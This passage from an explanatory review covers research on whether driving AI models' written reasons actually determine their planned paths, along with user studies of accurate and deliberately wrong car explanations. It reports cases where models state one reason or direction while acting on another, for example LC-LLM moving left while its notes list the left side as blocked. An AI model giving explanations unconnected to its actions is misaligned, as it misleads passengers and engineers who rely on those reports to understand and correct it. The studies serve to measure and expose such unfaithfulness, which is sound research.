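That test depends on what the car stores, and three long-standing rules do not require it to store its forecasts for other vehicles. US rules for event data recorders, the "black boxes" in ordinary cars, list quantities such as speed and braking. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, requires a log of events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. California law lets a manufacturer operate automated cars on public roads for purposes other than testing only if the cars store their sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

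The Californian requirement is the most useful of the three for explaining a decision. An engineer could rerun the forecasting stage and recover its output if she had the sensor data, the exact version of the software, any data the software had retained from before the recording began, and any random numbers it had used. Usually only the developer has all of these. A stored forecast would take up far less space than the sensor data, since ten seconds of one vehicle's path, at ten points a second, is only a hundred positions.

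## Tests of driving models that state their own reasons

A driving VLA writes a reason before it outputs a path, and a recorder could store that reason in a few hundred bytes. But the path may not depend on the stated reason, so an investigator who finds "move left because the car ahead is braking" in the log may still need to reconstruct why the car moved. LC-LLM, the text-based planner that DRIV-EX tested, moved left in one scene even though its own notes listed the left side as blocked.

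A mismatch between the model's stated reason and the car's path is easier to spot than a path that agrees with the reason but doesn't depend on it. To test for dependence, researchers have to change the reason and see whether the path changes too.

### Editing the reason while the images stay fixed

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests this coupling in four driving models. AutoVLA writes several steps of reasoning and then continues the same sequence with its path. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, two of NVIDIA's earlier Alpamayo models, write one sentence of reasoning, and a second network turns the language model's internal state into a path. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene and passes a list of numbers, not the text, to its planner.

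The researchers first let a model write its own reason and recorded the path. They then put an edited reason in its place, kept the images, the car's recent movement and the random seed the same, and let the model produce a new path. Because any change of wording can shift the output a little, they also ran a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect = d(path with the edited reason, original path) − d(path with the paraphrase, original path)

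Here d is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. The tests used 799 scenes from the DriveLM data set and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, with three random seeds each.

The researchers edited the text in five ways. Two removed its content, either by deleting it or by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision by substituting one from another scene, having a language model rewrite it ("nudge left" became "nudge right"), or negating it with a fixed template. The table shows how far each edit moved a model's path, as a percentage of how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the same model's cameras.

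| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Borrowed decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Shift with blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

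Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. That doesn't show that they relied on the text, since missing text is an unfamiliar input and may have disturbed the path simply by being unfamiliar. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's sentence made almost no difference, but all three changes of decision moved the path, so the sentence's content influenced it. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly only to the rewritten decision.

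### How much is 19 per cent?

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasons are only weakly coupled to the driving, because changing a decision had at most 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. (Measured at the end of the path instead of along its whole length, the figure was 23 per cent, or 2.09 m compared with 9.26 m.) But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, because it removes the lanes, traffic and signals all at once, while most edits to a sentence imply a much smaller change.

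Suppose a model planned to pass a parked van by moving 0.5 m to the right, and an edit changed "right" to "left" in its sentence. If the model followed the edit fully, the end of its path would move by 1 m, only 11 per cent of the 9.26 m. If an edit changed "keep speed" to "stop", following it fully could move the end of the path by 20 m or more. The same percentage could therefore mean that the sentence fully controls the path in one set of scenes and has almost no control in another.

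The measure also does not account for direction, so a path that moved 1 m to the right after the sentence changed to "left" would count as much as one that moved 1 m to the left. An average of 2.09 m could mean that the path moved by about that much in every scene, or that it moved by more than 8 m in a quarter of the scenes and not at all in the rest. Counting how often the new path matched the new decision would be more informative. The researchers had already labelled the decision in each edited reason, so they could make this count without running the models again.

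### Does the path go to the stated side?

Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited reasons with the paths. In scenes where the reason committed the car to moving left or right, they checked which side the path ended on.

| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Share | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
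| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |

ORION stated a definite direction too rarely for the test to give a result. The two Alpamayo models did no better than a coin toss, which would give 65 to 90 matches out of 155 about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers infer that the stated direction is almost no help in predicting where the car will go.

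Bends in the road may explain part of this. On a bend of radius R, a path of length L ends about L² / 2R to the side of a straight one. Over 60 m, a bend with a radius of 3.6 km, which few passengers would notice, moves the end of the path by 0.5 m, enough to cancel a half-metre nudge in the other direction. The published examples from the Alpamayo models are nudges around trucks and barricades, not lane changes, and a car that nudges around an obstacle may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. If bends usually shifted the end of the path more than nudges did, a model whose paths always matched its text would still score about 50 per cent. Manalu and colleagues do not describe any correction for curvature, but they show individual mismatches that they found by inspecting the paths, so measurement error is unlikely to account for all of them.

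Measuring distance from the centre of the lane would solve the problem. So would comparing two paths from the same scene, one with "left" in the reason and one with "right", because the bend would affect both equally. A full lane change, about 3.5 m, would be easier to tell apart from a gentle bend, but the study doesn't report lane changes separately.

AutoVLA's high score calls for caution for a different reason. Its path nearly always went to the stated side, but changing the stated decision moved the path very little. The stated decision and the path probably have a common cause in the driving instructions AutoVLA receives. An instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left. That sentence would accurately describe the manoeuvre to a passenger, but an engineer who changed the model's reasoning to fix a fault might find that the car drove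 exactly as before.

### Removing the object that the reason names

If a model gives a stopped truck as its reason, that reason should change when the truck is erased from the images. Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to erase the named object, along with its shadows and reflections, from every camera view in which it appeared. They then had the model write a new reason and plan a new path. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

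None of the new reasons mentioned the erased object, which is evidence that the models were describing what the cameras showed. But the new path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened. They also don't describe erasing objects that the original reason left out, which would show whether the named object mattered more than those near it.

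In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased every object they could detect, one at a time, from 210 city scenes and measured how far each removal moved the path planned by Alpamayo 1 (apparently another name for Alpamayo-R1). The average shifts are sensible: 0.66 m for a bus, 0.48 m for a traffic light, 0.46 m for a person and 0.35 m for a car. Red lights had more than three times the effect of green ones.

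The results for single scenes were much stranger. A pedestrian who had already crossed could matter more than one stepping into the road, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. When the researchers repeated the test with other random seeds, only about 40 per cent of the top three objects stayed in the top three.

Some of this instability may come from the set-up. The model received one still image from the front camera, with all other cameras blank, so it couldn't see how things were moving or whether a car was approaching from behind. Panda and colleagues suggest another cause, which would also apply on the road. If a pedestrian and two red lights are each reason enough to stop, removing any one of them changes nothing. "Stopping for the pedestrian" would then be a true reason that fails the removal test. The researchers studied only the path and didn't compare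 the objects named in the text with those whose removal changed it, so their results don't show whether the stated reasons were accurate.

### The claim that the reason is a by-product

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim against stated reasons in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They propose that the model's reasoning is a by-product of training, and that the model plans its path mainly from the text describing the car's speed, recent movement and route. To test this, they trained versions of the same model with different information and scored their driving over three seconds. One score compares the planned path with the recorded one, and the other comes from a simulation in which other traffic doesn't react to the model's driving.

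| Version of the model | Score against the recording | Score in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Images, written reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, no reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images, no reasons | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasons, but no speed, past movement or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| Images and reasons, with the stated decision swapped | 92.39 | 92.17 |

For the last row, Song and colleagues took a finished model and replaced its decision with an incompatible one from another scene. A model that followed the swapped decision should have scored much worse. Manalu and colleagues write that Song and colleagues didn't edit the reasons of a fixed model, but the current version of Song's paper includes this test.

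The other rows support the claim less well than they seem to. A model without any images scored as high as the rest, so a model could evidently handle these scenes for three seconds by carrying on as before. Reasoning has little chance to help in a test that doesn't require seeing the road. The result might differ for a lane change that depends on a car approaching from behind.

In their experiment most relevant to lane changes, Song and colleagues reversed the sideways part of the car's past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but kept the images and current speed the same. The planned manoeuvre switched sides, while the written reason still supported the original direction. They report this contradiction in every sample they inspected. The plan's dependence on past sideways movement resembles the dependence on sideways speed that DRIV-EX found in LC-LLM.

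They also measured attention while the model produced the path. In the final layer, 27 per cent went to the speed, movement and route text and 19 per cent to the model's own reasoning, but in the early and middle layers the reasoning received more. This doesn't fit their statement that the model relies "almost exclusively" on the other text, although attention is weak evidence of whether a text influenced the path.

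Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, report a similar disconnect between Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning and its path. They replaced the reasoning in one scene with several contradictory versions, and the path didn't change. That conflicts with the 14 to 19 per cent that Manalu and colleagues measured, but one scene is weaker evidence than 349. Both results could hold if the reasoning affects the path in some scenes but not others.

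### Reasons that come from the planner

The by-product claim may depend on where the training reasons came from. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain a human driver's path afterwards, so their driving model learned from reasons that had played no part in the driving. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead used three rule-based planners, one of which has an explicit rule for lane changes. As each planner drove in simulation, the researchers recorded the safety limits that applied, the manoeuvres it considered and the one it chose. They turned this record into text and trained a driving VLA to write the text and then the path.

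With three cameras, the model's average path error over three seconds was 45 per cent lower than that of a version trained on the same paths without the text. A short record of what the planner decided produced most of the gain, and a longer record that also explained the rejected options added a little more. This is good evidence that learning to write such reasons can help a model plan.

Gao and colleagues go further and say that the reasoning determines the action "by construction". That is true of the rule-based planners but not necessarily of the network that learned to imitate them. The network might have learned to produce the text and the path independently from the same images, with the text serving only as an extra training signal. Gao and colleagues could test this by changing "keep lane" to "change left" in the trained model's text and checking whether the path changes, but they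 report no such test.

Another approach is to reward a model during training when its path matches what it says. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), the vision-language-action driving model WorkDrive receives a reward when a label such as "change left" matches its path. Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and found no improvement, but they rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the right format, not agreement between the model's words and its path.

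Manalu and colleagues say that Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning and Alpamayo-R1 was not, which might explain why changed decisions affected Alpamayo-1.5 more consistently. However, *Drive the Thoughts* describes Alpamayo-R1 as trained with reinforcement learning too. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the model. Even if the training did differ, rewarding a model for agreement between its words and its path could produce the same result as in AutoVLA, where the two match because both follow from the same inputs.

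### Teaching a model to ask "what if"

A driving VLA could also learn to write counterfactual explanations itself. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five small vision-language models on accident videos. Before choosing to stop, slow down or keep going, each model wrote how the accident could have been avoided if its cause had been absent. For comparison, they trained the same models without that step.

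The what-if step made the models more cautious, whether or not there was danger. In videos of normal driving, one model chose to stop or slow down 69 per cent of the time with the step and 25 per cent without it. When the researchers added unrelated, harmless text to the input, the rate with the step rose to 79 per cent. Text about hazards raised it only to 72 per cent. As with AutoVLA, the presence of text seems to have mattered more than its meaning.

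Oh and Lee masked different parts of the video to see whether the models had identified the causes of the accidents. Human viewers changed their decisions mainly when the mask covered the object that caused the accident. The same model changed its decision in 52 per cent of cases when the mask covered the cause, 55 per cent when it covered an irrelevant object and 52 per cent when it covered background. The model had only three decisions to choose from, and changing them this often when only background was masked suggests that they were unstable to begin with. That instability would hide any real effect of masking the cause.

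The researchers found some evidence that the what-if text influences the decision. Models trained to write this text assigned a lower probability to the correct output when the text was left out. But leaving out a step that a model has always seen in training could have this effect whatever the step contained.

A further test used ordinary driving and an existing set of what-if questions. In scenes where the recorded car moved at least 0.5 m sideways, a model trained without the questions planned such a move 19 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a model trained with them. Most recorded driving is straight, so a model can lower its average error by moving sideways less often. An engineer who looked only at that average might think the what-if training had improved the model's reasoning when it had mainly made the model less likely to change lanes.

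### Whether the reason helps someone predict the next decision

All these tests check whether a model's explanation and the car's path are connected. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, counting an explanation as good if it helps someone predict what the model would do in a changed situation. A passenger who reads "I moved left because the car ahead was braking" should be able to predict that her car would have stayed in its lane if the car ahead had kept its speed. If her car would have moved left anyway, the explanation has misled her, even if it matches the path.

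Their system, CHIVE, applies this standard to language models that answer written requests. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model gave the range of numbers produced by a piece of code as 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. An investigating program generated the hypothesis that the names "max" and "min" in the code caused the mistake. When it replaced them with "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The explanation had predicted the result of an experiment that anyone could repeat.

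Karvonen and colleagues then tested three tools that describe a model's internal activations. A second language model had to predict whether an edit would change the first model's behaviour, with or without the tools' descriptions. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier studies where researchers planted a hidden behaviour for the tools to find. This is another reason to be cautious about the planted shortcuts in the DRIV-EX tests.

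Training gave more encouraging results. Models that practised predicting how edits would change their own answers improved, even on kinds of question they had not practised. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. A driving VLA could practise the same way, by predicting whether it would still have moved left with a rear gap of 30 m and then being given the edited scene to check its prediction.

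Existing driving tests don't check whether a model's stated reasons predict how it would behave in a changed scene. Chembu and colleagues ask models thousands of what-if questions, but their answer key describes how the recorded car would have behaved, not how the model would. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37 per cent correctly, below the 46 per cent expected from guessing, partly because unreadable answers count as wrong. Across 13 models, the correlation between the share of correct answers and the error in the planned path was about −0.1, though with so few models the true value could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. AXIS comes somewhat closer. It bases its explanations on simulations and has a judge guess the ego vehicle's next manoeuvre, but only in the original scene.

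An explanation can meet the stricter standard and still be wrong about which forecast the planner used, because the constant-speed and give-way planners make the same decision in every situation.

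## Studies of how people respond to the explanations

Most of the experiments on driving explanations discussed here asked people for ratings, which cannot separate whether an explanation helped a passenger understand her car from whether it only made her trust the car more. If she understands the car better, she should be better at predicting what it will do in slightly different traffic, or at noticing when an explanation gives the wrong reason, whereas more trust alone may make her feel safer without improving either ability.

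### Two surveys of CEMA's explanations

Gyevnar and colleagues ran two online surveys on CEMA, their method for explaining a planner's decisions from simulated alternative worlds. In the first, 54 people watched short animated driving scenes from above and explained in their own words what one car did. They wrote 408 explanations for the four scenes on which CEMA had been tested. The researchers discarded 26 as empty, highly personal or obviously incorrect, and picked 25 for each scene from those scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality.

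In the second survey, 200 people each watched two of the four scenes. For each scene they rated ten explanations from 1 to 5, drawn from five by CEMA and the 25 human ones. About half the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew that the car itself had produced them. The published estimates give these average ratings for someone with no experience of automated cars:

| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
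|---|---|---|
| CEMA's explanations labelled | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| No labels | 3.09 | 3.10 |

The difference between CEMA and the human writers has a standard error of about 0.08 in each row. Gyevnar and colleagues write that CEMA scored significantly higher when its explanations were not labelled, but their estimates show a small lead for CEMA only when participants knew which explanations came from the car. Across both groups, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Ratings depended far more on the individual explanation than on whether CEMA or a person wrote it. For the cut-in scene, the average ratings of the 30 explanations ranged from 1.80 to 4.11.

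The survey also included nine questions about trust in self-driving cars, again on a five-point scale. Half the participants answered them before seeing any explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, with a standard error of 0.05. The largest difference was on whether self-driving cars make predictable decisions (3.10 before, 3.33 after), and the smallest was on whether they are reliable (2.30 and 2.32). The survey didn't test whether participants could predict the cars' decisions, so those who found the cars more predictable may not have been any better at predicting them.

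Even the 0.11 difference is less certain than it looks, because the statistical model has no term for the individual participant. One person's nine answers therefore count almost as if nine people had given them, although someone who dislikes self-driving cars will probably give low scores throughout. If the average correlation between a person's answers were only 0.1, the standard error would rise to about 0.07, and chance could then reasonably explain the difference.

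Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that CEMA's explanations may increase trust more than human ones, because participants who rated CEMA's explanations higher also trusted self-driving cars more. The estimated increase was 0.35 points of trust per rating point (standard error 0.15), falling to about 0.23 for someone who gave the human explanations an average rating of 3. The corresponding association for human explanations was close to zero. However, half of the participants answered the trust questions before reading any explanations, so the explanations can't have caused their trust. People who already liked automated cars may have rated explanations from one more generously. Previous experience with automated driving had a much clearer association with trust, at 0.33 points (standard error 0.05).

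Neither survey measured whether people could tell a true explanation from a false one. The researchers had removed the obviously incorrect explanations, and they didn't ask participants which of the others were true. They also withheld the car's destination from the raters to avoid biasing them, so a rater who read that the car moved left to save time couldn't check whether it had moved left to follow its route.

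### Explaining by goals and by mechanisms

The human explanations come from a larger public collection called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions), which covers 14 scenes, including overtaking, roundabouts and a ball rolling into the road. The CEMA paper reports 1,308 explanations. The follow-up study, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2024), reports 1,347 after unusable answers were removed.

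For each scene, the 54 writers described what the car did, explained why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, explained how the scene had influenced it, and described changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. The last three tasks were meant to produce explanations by goal ("to avoid being slowed down"), by mechanism ("because the car ahead braked") and by counterfactual. A new group of 382 people then rated the 986 answers from those three tasks, with at least five ratings per answer.

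Raters judged that 73 per cent of the answers mixed at least two kinds of explanation. Even when writers were asked only to describe the car's actions, 38 per cent of the answers contained a phrase of purpose such as "in order to". Writers who were asked why the car had chosen one action over others wrote more about goals and less about other road users. Telling writers that the car was self-driving, rather than just "a car", had no detectable effect on how much they wrote about goals.

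The raters slightly preferred goal and mechanism answers to counterfactual ones. They rated the quality of goal answers 0.09 higher than that of counterfactual answers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), and the quality of mechanism answers 0.10 higher (0.05 to 0.14). On a question about when to trust the car, both advantages were only 0.04, and the interval for goals included zero. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the rater thought an explanation dealt with the car's goals, whichever request had produced it. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore recommend that designers consider giving priority to goals. But the same person judged an explanation's quality and its goal content in the same sitting, so a good general impression could have raised both scores.

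This is weak evidence against the counterfactual explanations that Gajcin and Dusparic recommend for non-experts. The people who wrote the counterfactual answers were asked for changes to the scene, but the raters judged them as explanations of why the car behaved as it did. One answer about a car that stopped at a crossing reads, "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking." It scored 2.13 out of 5, but it is a poor example of a counterfactual explanation because it gives no cause for the stop. A counterfactual that gave one might have scored better.

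Earlier experiments with simpler systems had favoured counterfactuals. Gyevnar and colleagues describe one by Celar and Byrne, who showed people the decisions of a program that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Participants were more satisfied with counterfactuals, such as "if the person had drunk 3 units", than with statements of what had caused the result. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, counterfactuals have also been better at helping people predict what such a system will do. Asking people to make predictions is closer to a test of understanding than asking for ratings, but the HEADD study included no comparable test for driving.

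A goal can also be too general to help. Gyevnar and colleagues cite a lane-change experiment in which high-level reasons alone, such as "lane change" or "turn", had little effect on drivers' trust. They conclude that explanations need finer detail, such as relative position or acceleration. The 30 participants went through four lane changes in a driving simulator, and those given only high-level reasons also made worse decisions.

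### What happens when the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, gave people deliberately wrong explanations. They made 10- to 30-second videos of an automated car in a driving simulator. Each video had three versions, with identical driving but different soundtracks and dashboard texts. In one scene, the car brakes for a pedestrian. The accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist. In the third, both were wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

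The 232 participants, whose average age was under 24, each saw all three versions of nine scenes. The 24 scenes in the final analysis include a car moving from the far right lane of a motorway to the far left to avoid an accident, and a car overtaking a slow one.

| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
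| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The standard errors are about 0.06 for the 0–10 ratings and one percentage point for reliance, so the drops are too large to be due to chance. A wrong reason alone cut satisfaction by half and reduced the share of people willing to rely on the car by a third. When the stated manoeuvre was also wrong, satisfaction and confidence fell further if acting on it would have caused a crash. Comfort may have fallen too (p = 0.07), but reliance, which was already very low, did not clearly change.

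Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that participants' confidence in the driving fell, because the driving never changed. Whether the participants were wrong to trust it less depends on how the car produces its explanations. If the planner and the explanation use the same list of detected objects, an explanation that calls a pedestrian a cyclist suggests that the planner made the same error, and a passenger has good reason to worry. If the explanation comes from a separate surrogate model, the error may have nothing to do with the driving. The participants didn't know which kind of system they were watching, and most passengers wouldn't know either.

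After the experiment, participants rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important than the car's driving ability in deciding whether to rely on the car. The driving was good in every video, so only the explanations gave people a reason to change their answers. Kaufman and colleagues accept that this may have made explanations seem more important. The result doesn't mean that passengers would put up with bad driving if the explanations were good.

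Participants' general trust in automated cars did not clearly change over the session, except that by the end they felt they understood less about why such cars make decisions. This is a self-report, but it was a sensible reaction to hearing two false explanations for every true one.

These results apply to errors that people can see. A viewer who hears "cyclist" while watching a pedestrian can spot the mistake without knowing how the software works, and seeing the same scene with three different explanations makes the mistake more obvious. But many false explanations of a lane change would fit the video, such as "to pass the slow car" when the car was preparing for a fork in the road.

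Some evidence suggests that people miss errors of this kind. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended not to notice wrong explanations and believed the system anyway. That study was not about driving, and Kaufman and colleagues expect ordinary people to be better at spotting errors there. A direct test would show participants a lane change with either its true reason or a false one that fits the video equally well. If comfort and reliance were the same for both, explanations would be raising trust whether or not they were true.

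People may also prefer explanations that help them less. In a driving study by Koo and others, which Kaufman and colleagues describe, people drove more safely when the car told them both what it was doing and why, but they preferred to hear only why. *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covers three driving situations, including lane changes, and had 270 valid participants. It compares rational explanations, emotional ones and none at all, so it tests the style of an explanation rather than its truth.

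### Following a decision tree

Asking people to work something out gives firmer evidence than asking for a rating, provided that the task requires understanding the car. Qian and Zhao (2026) used a task of the first kind in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. SILVER is a method that uses Shapley values to turn a learned policy into a simpler model, in this case a decision tree for a policy that played the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In each of four trials, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning saw a moment from the game together with the tree, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, and asked how much they would rely on the tree's decisions.

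An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, even if the original policy would have acted differently. Qian and Zhao report that a tree for another game, Road Runner, agreed with its policy in only 54.7 per cent of situations. Someone who read that tree perfectly would score 100 per cent by their measure but be wrong about the policy almost half the time. The researchers fitted the Ms. Pac-Man tree to 36 situations near the boundaries between actions. It scored slightly higher than its policy, so the two sometimes acted differently, as with the power-grid tree.

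The tree's conditions are also hard to connect with the game. A neural network had reduced the screen to 16 numbers, called features, and nobody knows what they stand for. In one published example, the reader checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, and arrives at action 7. A reader can follow these steps without knowing whether a ghost is nearby. Qian and Zhao list the missing meanings as a limitation and hope to fix it with models that can describe images.

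A lane-change tree could use speeds and gaps, which a driver would understand, but the scoring problem would remain. If the tree always predicted "keep lane", every participant would get every answer right, but none would foresee a lane change.

To measure understanding, researchers would have to ask participants to predict what the policy will do, including in scenes where it disagrees with the tree. They would also need a comparison group that had watched the policy drive but never seen the tree, because people can learn a lot about a driver by watching. If the group with the tree predicted lane changes no better, they would have learned nothing useful about the policy from the tree, even if they found it easy to read.
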